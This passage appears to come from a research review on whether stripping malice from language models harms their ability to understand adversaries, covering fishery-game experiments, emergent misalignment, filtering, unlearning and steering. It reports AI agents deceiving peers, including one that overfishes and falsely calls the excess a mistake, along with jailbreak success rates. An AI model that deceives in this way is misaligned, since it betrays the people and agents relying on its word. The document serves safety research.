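| Four original, one prosocial | 14 of 15 | 11.7 |
| Four original, one antisocial | 0 of 15 | 3.7 |

A single antisocial agent ruined every group. It took 23 tons of fish on average in the first month, while its four companions took 10 each. In all 15 runs, it privately planned that month to mislead the others, and it later broke 82 percent of its promises about its next catch. In one run, the antisocial agent, Luke, agreed to a limit of 10 tons but privately chose 12, because it could pass off such a small excess as a mistake. Luke told the others the excess was unintentional, did the same the next month, and took half of the remaining fish the month after.

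Part of this could be a reasonable response to a mistaken belief, since an agent that expects the others to strip the lake has good reason to fish while it can. In another run, Luke reasoned before the first catch that the other fishermen were probably using "similar strategies of deception and coercion". All four took exactly 10 tons. Luke's prediction was clearly wrong, in the way Kelley and Stahelski would expect of a competitor.

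The failure probably greatly reduced the antisocial agent's own catch, which it was supposed to maximize. The reported averages and inequality of the catches imply that it took very roughly 60 tons per run, compared with 113 tons for each agent in the groups of original models.

But fear of other people's greed doesn't explain all of the misconduct. It gives no reason to help a stranger with a malicious request, or to help more when the stranger has a record of exploiting people. Training that described only AI users seems to have changed the assistant's character as well.

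### What else could explain the change

The antisocial documents may also have described assistants that go along with exploitation, which the models then copied. To test this, Kumar and colleagues generated a second antisocial collection, using instructions and filters to suppress descriptions of how assistants behave. Models trained on it still endorsed the antisocial claims nearly every time, scored only 30 on the alignment questions, and caused every fishery they joined to collapse. They planned to mislead the others in the first month in 10 of 15 runs, down from all 15.

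Documents about misaligned AI seem to have done much less damage to the models than documents about bad people. Models trained on the AI documents kept an alignment rating of 85 and never planned to mislead the other fishermen, although in 11 of 15 runs they took more than their share in the first month. Five of the 15 groups they joined survived the year.

Models trained on stories of misfortune that was nobody's fault did not start seeing bad intent in harmless requests, so the gloominess of the text wasn't the cause either.

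A small amount of antisocial text was enough to change the models' beliefs. When antisocial documents made up 1 percent of the training text, the models endorsed the antisocial account 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for models trained on web text alone. The models' behavior matched this change less closely. Models trained with 1 percent antisocial text sent an unfamiliar person $4.4, and models trained only on antisocial text sent $3.5, which is still more than the original model sent.

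Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and most of the main pattern held. The antisocial copies again had the darkest personality scores and the lowest alignment rating, and no fishery that included one survived. They sent a stranger $1.1, while the prosocial copies sent $3.4.

Other results differed. Antisocial OLMo expected slightly more money back than prosocial OLMo, rather than less. The fishery was fragile even without antisocial models, since groups of original OLMo models survived in only three of five runs and groups of prosocial ones never survived. Like Qwen, antisocial OLMo sent more to a device with an exploitative record than to a person with the same record, but prosocial OLMo sent the device even more. Kumar and colleagues report no OLMo results for the test of intent, so the 78 percent figure comes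 from Qwen alone.

These results are evidence against a clean separation between a model's picture of others and its own character. A developer who gives a model plenty of text about malicious users to make it less naive might also make it behave worse. However, the documents in this experiment made the extreme claim that most people who use AI want to exploit someone. Kumar and colleagues did not test text that describes in detail how extortionists and sadists operate without claiming that they are the majority, and such text may well be less harmful.

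### Separate directions for the speaker and the other side

The behavior of these models suggests that their picture of others is tied to their own character, but the internal evidence is more mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also examined whose emotion the model was representing. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and randomly assigned each party an emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They then extracted directions for each party's emotions, both while that party was speaking and while the other was.

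The directions matched by role in the conversation (present speaker or other speaker) rather than by identity (human or assistant). For example, the direction for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks was very similar to the direction for the human's anger while the human speaks. The direction for the other speaker's anger was also much the same whether that speaker was the human or the assistant. But the directions for the present speaker's anger and the other speaker's anger were nearly orthogonal, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. Renaming the parties Person 1 and Person 2 made little difference.

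While the hospital's purchasing agent writes its own messages, the model can represent the supplier's hostility along one direction and the agent's own along another. These separate directions are the best internal evidence that a developer might be able to weaken the agent's hostility while leaving its recognition of the supplier's hostility mostly intact.

However, neither direction is specific to the assistant. When the model simulates the supplier's next message, the supplier becomes the present speaker, and the model would represent the supplier's hostility with the same direction it uses for the assistant's hostility when the assistant speaks. Restricting the intervention to the assistant's own turns may not solve this. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion directions taken from third-person stories resemble those for the present speaker, even when the assistant was telling the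 story. So an assistant that writes a forecast of an angry supplier's actions is probably also using the present-speaker direction.

Deleting that direction could therefore leave a model that detects hostility but can't portray it very well. If the model predicts other agents by simulating them, its predictions would also become less accurate.

The other-speaker directions also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react, so they don't purely describe the other party. Identifying someone's emotion also doesn't necessarily reveal their disposition. A sadist may be cheerful while hurting someone, and an extortionist may be calm, so a model that tracks anger accurately could still miss both.

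In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) located a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models. In conversations, this direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering. Directions for fear and for negative emotion in general did the opposite. Whether a concept applies to the model or to someone else can evidently matter a lot, and the pattern differs between concepts, so we can't assume that findings about anger or pain also hold for cruelty.

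### A feature for villains

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports what looks like direct evidence of entanglement. Emergent misalignment is the broad malice that a model can develop after training on insecure code or on wrong advice about car maintenance. To find out what changes inside the model, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

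The researchers started with 2.1 million features in GPT-4o and picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. They steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. When they turned up the strongest feature, which they call the "toxic persona", the original GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed the misconduct.

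In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The model appears to use one feature both for processing a villain's lines and for behaving like a villain itself.

This may be compatible with the near-orthogonal directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found, although it seems to contradict them. The toxic persona feature could represent that the current speaker is toxic, whether that speaker is a quoted villain or the assistant. That would explain why it is active both on quotes and when the assistant misbehaves. The feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to adopt a persona, which fits this reading. A polite assistant answering an abusive customer would be a useful test. If the feature were inactive during the assistant's reply while the model still understood the abuse,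 removing the feature would threaten the model's ability to portray villains more than its ability to recognize them. Wang and colleagues' experiments don't settle this because they measured the assistant's conduct, not how well a steered model understands bad characters.

They also found that misaligned conduct is easy to reverse. Fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to about 0.1 percent. It seems more plausible that these examples changed which character the assistant plays, since so few are unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about villains from an enormous amount of text. If so, a model's conduct can change a great deal while its knowledge of bad characters stays roughly the same.

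Kumar and colleagues give a reason not to rely too heavily on any of these directions. The internal difference between their prosocial and antisocial models pointed toward roles such as caregiver and altruist at one end and saboteur, spy and hacker at the other. But steering along the combined persona direction changed the amount sent in the trust game by at most 9 cents and hardly affected beliefs about users. Moderate steering along a negative-emotion direction changed that amount by at most 13 cents. These directions don't account for much of any link between a model's beliefs about people and how it treats them in the game.

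Two representations can therefore be at right angles inside a model and still change together when a developer trains it. However, Kumar and colleagues did not try steering in the fishery or on malicious requests, where the worst conduct appeared, so a persona feature like the one in GPT-4o could still have caused that conduct.

### Whether malice improves understanding

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether making a model malicious enriches its portrayals of others, as we would expect if bad character helped it understand bad characters or people in general. They found roughly the opposite. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code, which made them misaligned, and trained matching copies on secure code as a control. Each model then played 100 characters, including a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora. In each role,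 it answered 30 questions about moral values ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5.

After the harmful training, the characters' answers became more extreme and less consistent. In GPT-4o, harmful training raised the share of answers at the extremes of the scale from 19 to 73 percent, while training on secure code raised it to 48 percent. Across the four models, harmful training reduced the consistency of repeated answers by an average of 75 percent, and secure code by 60 percent. Unstable answers usually moved by one point after secure training but often moved by two or more after harmful training, so that the same character might mildly agree with a statement once and reject it the next time.

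The models had not simply become less capable. None of the four showed a statistically detectable loss on a test of general knowledge, and GPT-4o scored 300 out of 300 on a simple task that required the same answer format. The results were similar when GPT-4o took a personality questionnaire in the same 100 roles.

Costa and Vicente conclude that harmful training can damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. This explanation partly competes with the idea that the assistant has merely started playing a villain. When the original models played openly toxic characters, they gave care and fairness low ratings. Most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both highly, along with nearly everything else. Those answers look more like the result of a poorly defined character than a malicious one, although a model's character could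 be both.

They also recorded the internal state of one of the models, Qwen3-235B, as it took on each of 1,000 characters. After harmful training, the differences between characters were spread over fewer dimensions, but the effect was small in most of the network. Averaged over all 94 layers, the gap between harmful and secure training was about half a percentage point, and it reached 7 points only in the last layer.

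This is evidence against the view that malice improves understanding, but it has limits. Filling in a questionnaire as a tour guide is very different from predicting what an extortionist will do. Costa and Vicente also had no true answers to compare the ratings with, so they showed that the portrayals became cruder and less stable, not that they became less accurate. And even if adding malice does damage, removing it could too.

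The secure-code control may be the more relevant result for a developer who wants to remove malevolence. The secure code contained nothing malicious, yet training on it reduced the models' consistency by most of the amount that harmful training did. Fine-tuning a model for kindness could have a similar effect. An evaluator who then found cruder portrayals of adversaries might blame the missing malevolence for damage that almost any narrow fine-tuning would have done.

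## What filtering, unlearning and steering take away with malice

A developer can try to reduce a model's malice by filtering the data before training, by unlearning after training, or by steering while the model runs. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on easier targets than malice, such as abusive language and knowledge of hacking. Their results still give some idea of what else each method damages and whether ordinary tests would reveal the damage.

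### Filtering out abusive text

Developers commonly remove toxic text, such as slurs and threats, from pretraining data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested this practice in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), they found that removing such text made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas.

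Li and colleagues then ran a more controlled experiment. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on C4, a large collection of web text whose makers had filtered out most toxic content. They added different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse, so that it made up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the training text. They kept the amount of clean text the same, so having less of it couldn't explain any damage. They trained two copies on each mixture.

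The models then classified short texts about minority groups and other targets of prejudice as toxic or not, and they got better at this as the share of 4chan in their training data rose. Their general knowledge hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25 percent, models trained on equal amounts of text scored between 31.2 percent with no 4chan and 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have seen little reason to keep the forum posts and would have missed that filtering them out made the models worse at detecting toxicity. But scores this close to guessing are weak evidence of what a much more capable model would gain or lose.

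Li and colleagues also checked whether the models differed internally, not just in their answers. For each attention head, a component that moves information between words, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a model's internal activity. They then measured how well each probe separated toxic from harmless text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained with none. More importantly, the 4chan model had more heads whose probes separated the two kinds of text very well.

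So the clean model could still recognize abuse, but its concept of abuse was somewhat poorer, which is a mild form of knowledge loss.

### Why rare concepts become entangled

Li and colleagues think that a model represents rare concepts badly because it has to fit more concepts into its internal space than the space has dimensions. Some directions must then overlap, and a concept that seldom appears in training may end up sharing a direction with more common ones. They measure the entanglement of concept i by comparing its direction with every other concept's direction and taking the closest match:

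Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v has length one, so the product is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A score of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies on the same line as at least one of them. The formula drops the sign because opposite directions are entangled too. If kindness were exactly the reverse of cruelty, changing one would always change the other.

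Some entanglement is unavoidable. With N concepts in M dimensions, the most entangled concept must score at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). Li and colleagues trained toy models with 12 artificial patterns in four dimensions. The minimum for that setup is 0.43, but the usual score was about 0.8. When they made some patterns rare in the training data, those patterns were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as the rare patterns were made more common.

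They computed this score only for the toy models and used probes for Olmo. It's plausible that filtering makes toxicity more entangled in a real language model, but the probes are indirect evidence of this.

### Abusive text and easier suppression

If a model has a cleaner direction for toxicity, steering should suppress toxicity with less damage to everything else. Li and colleagues tested this by steering 30 attention heads at different strengths. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100. Prediction loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, and lower is better for both measures.

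| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The 4chan model was more toxic before steering, but with weak steering it became less toxic than the clean model did with strong steering, and its predictions suffered about a tenth of the damage. Strong steering almost eliminated toxicity in the 4chan model but did more damage there than in the clean model. When more than 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan, the steered models became more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

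Other kinds of training gave mixed results. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lowered toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 27.5 in the model with 10 percent 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, the two were nearly equal, at 39.3 and 37.6. With strong steering, an automated attack designed to extract harmful answers succeeded 46 percent of the time against the clean model and 38.5 percent against the 4chan model, compared with at least 80 percent against either without steering.

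If the same holds for malice, a developer who wants a model that behaves kindly but understands cruelty should leave cruel text in the training data and correct the model's behavior afterwards. Kumar and colleagues' antisocial documents did harm even in small amounts, but they all made the same claim about people, and the models encountered them late in training. Forum abuse makes no such consistent claim, and the Olmo models encountered it alongside the rest of their training data. The content and timing of malicious text may therefore matter more than its quantity.

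### When filtering appears to cost nothing

Other filtering experiments found very little damage. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on web text, either unfiltered or with clean documents replacing those that a toxicity classifier had flagged. For a model with the design of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, filtering reduced the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts from 59 to 35 percent. The model's predictions of ordinary text improved very slightly, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a story passage fell from 50.7 to 49.5 percent.

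But these tests could not have shown whether a model had lost much of its understanding of abusive speech, because Coalson and colleagues removed toxic passages from both language tests. They did this so that models would not score lower for being less likely to produce such text. Their main experiments also don't test whether the models can recognize toxicity.

Their alternative, IF-Guide, keeps the toxic text in the data. It estimates which words in the training data most encourage toxic output, then trains the model to assign those words a low probability. This reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 8.5 percent. It also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity (roughly, a measure of how poorly the model predicts each word) from 17.8 to 23.0.

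In another model, Coalson and colleagues checked whether toxic words became likely at any layer, even if the model didn't write them. The probability of these words rose sharply about two thirds of the way through the layers in both the untreated model and one that had received preference training. With IF-Guide, it never exceeded 0.4 percent. They conclude that the treated model avoids toxic concepts entirely.

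One of their other results makes me-too readings of that conclusion risky.

Researchers took a model treated with IF-Guide and computed the average difference between its internal activity on toxic prompts and on harmless ones. They then shifted the model's activity along this difference. Shifting it in one direction had no effect, but shifting it in the other raised the share of prompts with a toxic continuation to 100 percent, higher than the same procedure achieved in the untreated model. This is hard to explain if the treated model had no concept of toxic language, so IF-Guide probably suppressed the model's portrayal of abuse and left at least some of the underlying knowledge in place.

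### Unlearning by disrupting the model's internal state

Unlearning starts from a finished model and usually minimizes a sum of two terms:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the material it should lose. The retain loss, weighted by λ, rises if the model changes on material it should keep. Developers need the retain loss because training a model only to do badly on some texts tends to damage unrelated abilities too, as Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*.

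One widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in biological, chemical and cyber attacks. It works as follows:

1. Choose one layer of the model and a random direction, which stays fixed.
2. Give the model hazardous text, such as hacking guides, and train it so that the layer's state moves toward a very long vector in that direction.
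3. Give it ordinary text from Wikipedia, and penalize any departure from the original model's state.
4. Change only the parameters of that layer and the two before it, and repeat.

The later layers can't process the inflated state correctly, so the model's answers on hazardous topics fail. None of these steps identifies which parts of the state carry the dangerous knowledge. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods of this type for this omission, because hazardous and harmless knowledge can overlap in the same internal space.

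Li, Pan and colleagues applied RMU to three open models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after. Random guessing would get 25 percent right.

| Questions | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack knowledge (target) | 44 → 28 | 50 → 29 | 52 → 31 |
| Computer security | 65 → 45 | 84 → 46 | 80 → 58 |
| Virology | 52 → 26 | 57 → 22 | 50 → 34 |
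| College computer science | 50 → 49 | 63 → 57 | 64 → 67 |
| All of MMLU | 58 → 57 | 73 → 71 | 68 → 67 |

The method worked as intended on the target questions, and the overall MMLU score fell by only one or two points. But Yi-34B lost 38 points in computer security, a subject its developers would presumably want it to know. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a 38-point loss in one lowers the average by only two thirds of a point.

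Li, Pan and colleagues wanted to preserve basic security knowledge, such as the fact that ransomware is a type of malware, but they acknowledge that RMU unlearned too much. They had collected harmless texts on computing and biology that might have protected the neighboring subjects. Retaining text similar to the hazardous text, however, tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget. RMU therefore worked better when the retained text was very different, which made the knowledge closest to the target the hardest to protect.

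This is a bad sign for adversary modeling, where the knowledge worth keeping is very close to what a developer might want to remove. If someone used this method to stop the hospital's purchasing agent from writing extortion threats, it might also remove the agent's knowledge of how extortion works. That loss would barely lower the agent's score on a general exam.

### Lost knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

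It's unclear how much of this knowledge the models lost. Li, Pan and colleagues trained probes to recover the correct answers from the unlearned models' internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. But Barez and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the effect of this kind of unlearning to noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful context. If that is right, the model still recognizes the topic well enough to trigger the noise.

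In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) distinguish between suppressing a behavior, weakening the representations behind it, and true forgetting, which would leave the model equivalent to one that had never seen the material. They review three families of methods and conclude that none achieves true forgetting.

Knowledge that only comes back after more training doesn't help a model that has to recognize an attack now, but it may help an attacker. When Li, Pan and colleagues unlearned cyberattack knowledge in an open model and then fine-tuned it on the same hacking texts, its performance recovered. A defender could end up with a model that misses attacks but that someone else can retrain to carry them out.

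Newer methods seem more precise. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, sharply reduced what Google's Gemma 2 9B knew about cyberattacks, with negligible damage to its knowledge of general computing. But RMU also mostly preserved knowledge of college computer science while damaging knowledge of computer security, so good results on general computing don't show that basic security knowledge survived.

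Easley and Farquhar's unlearning method could also make dangerous requests look ordinary to the model. They first train a classifier to detect from the model's internal state whether a request calls for forbidden knowledge, then train the model until the classifier no longer can. This removes an internal difference that the model might also use to recognize that a request is dangerous. Their defense against jailbreaks instead trains the model to represent a disguised malicious request in the same way as an openly malicious one that it already refuses. If this works as intended, it should make malice easier to recognize.

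Barez and colleagues warn that removing dual-use knowledge can create blind spots. For example, a model that no longer understands security vulnerabilities in detail may fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new situations. Keeping a model safe may therefore require some of the knowledge developers want to remove. They also doubt that developers can reliably correct a model's values by removing knowledge, since values emerge from much of what a model knows and can do. These are arguments rather than experimental results, but the losses in computer security fit the first argument well.

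One response is to give approved users, such as security professionals, access to the original model. The Center for AI Safety proposes this in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark*, noting that knowledge of adversarial tactics helps people find and fix vulnerabilities. This works when a person does the defending, but an AI system that has to recognize the adversary itself needs that knowledge.

### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

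Researchers had long suspected that entanglement increases the collateral damage from unlearning. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning method, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the model's structure. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the data and methods the same and varied the model.

They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia and treated biology, about 3.7 percent of the text, as the knowledge to remove. To control how entangled biology was with other knowledge, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) to confine chosen knowledge to a small part of a network.

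In each block of the network, the researchers reserved a small section for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in another component. Training on biology articles could change only this section. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the section off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles could change the whole network. The researchers applied these rules to six models for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of their training. By three measures, biology was less entangled with other topics the longer the rules applied, with the biggest change between 40 and 60 percent.

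Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. With RMU and one other method, the least entangled models lost about a quarter as much of their other knowledge as the most entangled model. With the third method, the most entangled model lost about 1.3 times as much as the least entangled models, but the models' results overlapped too much to be sure of the difference.

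They also measured the effect on medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology and which the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. Unlearning damaged knowledge of these subjects more than knowledge of distant ones. Lower entanglement reduced the damage with two of the methods, but the results for RMU were less clear.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the masking may have changed something besides entanglement, and their models are tiny by current standards. Even so, this is the best evidence that entanglement causes some of the collateral damage rather than just accompanying it. If the result extends to malice, the damage from removing malice will depend on how each model represents it, so two models that behave equally well could lose very different amounts of their ability to model adversaries.

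### What erasing a direction leaves behind

Steering doesn't require any retraining. To erase a concept with direction v, where v has length one, a developer measures how far the model's internal state x extends along v and subtracts that part:

x′ = x − (x · v)v

Suppose the unit vector v represents the model's own malice and the unit vector w represents malice in other people. If the cosine of the angle between them is c, erasing v leaves w with 1 − c² of its squared length. That is 99 percent at c = 0.1, 75 percent at c = 0.5, and 36 percent at c = 0.8.

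Sofroniew and colleagues' results for anger suggest that c could be close to zero when a model represents the other speaker in a conversation, but much higher when it writes a story about someone. Nobody seems to have measured c for malevolence.

The surviving share describes the geometry of one direction, not the model's ability. What the model can still recognize depends on how strong the signal was originally and how later layers use what remains.

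Suppose evidence of someone's malice moves the state five units along w, while random variation has a standard deviation of one unit in every direction. If later layers classify a person as malicious when the reading along w is above 2.5, they correctly flag 99 percent of malicious people and wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of harmless ones.

Erasing v when c = 0.8 lowers the average reading for a malicious person from 5 to 1.8, so the later layers catch only 12 percent. But the random variation along w also shrinks, and most of the information remains. If the later layers lowered their threshold to 0.9, they would catch 93 percent and wrongly flag 7 percent. A surviving share of 36 percent is therefore compatible with either a nearly useless detector or a fairly good one, and a little more training might turn the first into the second.

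Real models may represent malice in several directions, or rebuild it in later layers from other clues, so they could still recognize it even if c were 1. With a low c, a model might recognize a malicious person but need the erased direction to predict what that person would do.

Many steering methods subtract a fixed amount of v instead of erasing it. This shifts every state equally, so it removes no information about how people differ, but it biases the readings. In the same example, subtracting three units of v would lower every reading along w by 2.4, and later layers with the original threshold would identify only 54 percent of malicious people. The model would still distinguish better people from worse ones, but it would rate them all as kinder than they are, which resembles expectation loss.

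### Persona vectors

The best-known attempt to control a trait like malevolence by steering is *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method derives a direction, or vector, for a character trait from only a plain-language description of it, and uses the layer where steering has the strongest effect. The traits included evil, sycophancy (flattering the user) and hallucination (making things up). *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that adding a vector induces misaligned behavior and subtracting it suppresses that behavior.

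A developer can subtract such a vector whenever the finished model answers, or add it while the model is learning from data that might make it evil. In the second method, called preventative steering, the added vector already supplies the evil that the model would otherwise learn from the data, so training tends to build less of it into the model's parameters. The developer then removes the vector, ideally leaving a model that learned everything else in the data.

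Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* that checks on this recommendation had measured only ability. They tested preventative steering on three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the vectors for sycophancy and hallucination rather than evil. As they increased the steering strength, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points and the models' answers stayed coherent.

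The models' willingness to help with harmful requests changed far more. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded when Tang and colleagues fine-tuned models on hallucinated answers, without steering and with the strongest preventative steering:

| Model | No steering | Strongest steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 6% |

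The models' scores for hallucination, the trait the steering was supposed to prevent, stayed at 70 percent or higher. The training data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, and the steering may mainly have counteracted this. With sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent, and for Llama the success rate rose slightly, from 8 to 12 percent. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences may be noise, but the fall from 91 to 6 percent is unlikely to be.

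The side effect here mostly made the models safer, but it shows that steering can preserve a model's general knowledge while greatly changing something the knowledge test doesn't measure. Subtracting an "evil" vector might likewise leave MMLU scores unchanged but alter what a model expects evil people to do.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* gives some evidence for this worry. The researchers steered a model toward evil and had it continue stories about other people. One story began with a person finding a flaw in a system and thinking about the implications, and the steered model made him want to exploit it to "wreak havoc on the entire world". In another, a man called Alex had a chance to take revenge on someone who had hurt him, and the model turned him into a psychopath who tortures people for fun. Steering affected the people the model described as well as the model's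 own manner.

These examples are selected and show steering in only one direction, so they don't establish what subtracting the vector does. If subtraction has the opposite effect, the model will tend to describe people as milder than they are, which would be a serious fault in a system that has to predict what a vengeful person will do.

Preventative steering may be safer for adversary modeling because the developer subtracts nothing when the model is in use. But it only keeps a model from acquiring malice from a particular set of training data, so any malice the model already had may remain.

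### From abuse and hacking to malice

Applying results about abuse and hacking to malice is an inference, and it is weaker in some places than in others.

Abusive language is a poor proxy for malice. The supplier can threaten to cancel the hospital's orders without using a rude word, so a toxicity filter would probably leave its message in the training data. A model trained without slurs can still learn a great deal about extortion, revenge and cruelty from novels, history books and court reports. A filter that removed malice would have to remove much of this writing, and might do far more damage than the filters researchers have tested.

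Another difference is that spite and revenge appear throughout human writing, whereas hazardous facts, such as how to exploit a particular software flaw, appear in relatively few texts. This probably makes an understanding of malice harder to erase completely. It also links malice to more concepts, including anger, punishment, deterrence and justice, which a clumsy attempt at removal could damage.

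The inference is strongest about which abilities removing malice is likely to damage. Unlearning did the most harm to subjects close to the target, both in the large models that lost computer security and virology and in the small ones that lost biology, and understanding other people's malice is about as close to malice as a subject can be. The size of the damage is much harder to predict. Yi-34B's 38-point loss in computer security came from one method applied to one kind of knowledge, and there is no good reason to expect a similar number for malice.

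## Whether models trained to be good can still portray and detect bad characters

Developers have trained most language models in use to be helpful, honest and harmless. This is the closest they come to removing malevolence on a large scale, so it matters whether the models can still play a villain, predict what one will do, or tell when one is lying.

### Playing villains from novels

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 models play fictional characters. Their test, Moral RolePlay, uses 800 characters from 325 scenes in a large collection of literary dialogue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had sorted the characters into four moral levels, and the test includes 200 from each. Paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Flawed-but-good characters mean well but may use questionable methods. Egoists put themselves first and are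 often manipulative, but don't necessarily wish anyone harm. Villains, such as the cruel boy king Joffrey Baratheon, try to hurt people or cause chaos.

The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and had to stay in the character's persona and tone. It then gave a profile of the character and described the scene. Language models acting as judges listed everything the character said, did or thought that didn't fit the profile, and rated each flaw from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

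score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × Dₘ + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the ratings, Dₘ is the worst single rating, and T is the number of times the character speaks. T offsets the extra chances to go wrong in a long scene. A character who speaks six times and has two flaws, rated 2 and 3, scores 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

| Characters | Share of the full collection | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
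| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

The models scored 0.59 lower when playing villains than when playing paragons. Rating a character's worst flaw 4 instead of 3 would lower the score by about as much (0.6), so the models played villains somewhat worse but didn't fail completely. Speaking four fewer times would also lower the score by 0.6, so a villain who said less would score lower for the same mistakes.

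Most of the drop in the average, 0.43, comes between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. The average drops only another 0.09 between egoists and villains. The models therefore seem to have trouble with selfishness and manipulation, while a character's wish to hurt people seems to add little difficulty. Most extortionists would count as egoists on this scale.

The wording of the prompt made almost no difference. Villains averaged 2.61 when the prompt told the model "you are" the character, and 2.60 when it told the model it was playing the role. Reasoning before answering didn't help either. In seven models that can answer with or without reasoning, villains averaged 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

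Models that played manipulative characters badly often made them crudely aggressive. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the scheming queen Maeve tries to seduce the paranoid king Erawan so that he will let her into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote this as a shouting match in which Maeve hurled insults and Erawan threatened to send her back "in pieces". The judge deducted 16 points. GLM-4.6, which played villains best overall, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations and lost 8 points. If the hospital's purchasing agent rehearsed its dispute with the supplier played in Claude's style, it would prepare for insults and might be fooled by a polite message offering a false compromise.

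### Whether safety training is to blame

Yi and colleagues think safety training causes the fall, because it discourages the deceit and selfishness these roles require. This is plausible, but their evidence for it is fairly weak.

The most direct test would compare the same models before and after safety training. Yi and colleagues instead compared different companies' models, without measuring how much safety training each had received. They noted that Claude models are known for strong safety training and that Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 16th of 18 at playing villains. But the two models ranked below it, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, do not have that reputation. Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 also had two of the largest drops in score between flawed-but-good characters and egoists, at 0.65 and 0.56.

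The longer 2025 version of *Too Good to be Bad* breaks the penalties down by character trait. Among villains, hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52) had some of the highest average penalties, as the safety explanation predicts. The figures for loyalty fit that explanation badly, because safety training presumably doesn't discourage the trait. Loyal villains had an average penalty of 3.74, and even loyal paragons (3.43) had a higher average than cruel villains (3.33).

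Average penalties also varied far more between individual villains than between traits. Kate in *East of Eden* and Lilith in *City of Glass* are both listed as malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative, but Kate's average penalty was 3.70 and Lilith's was 1.89.

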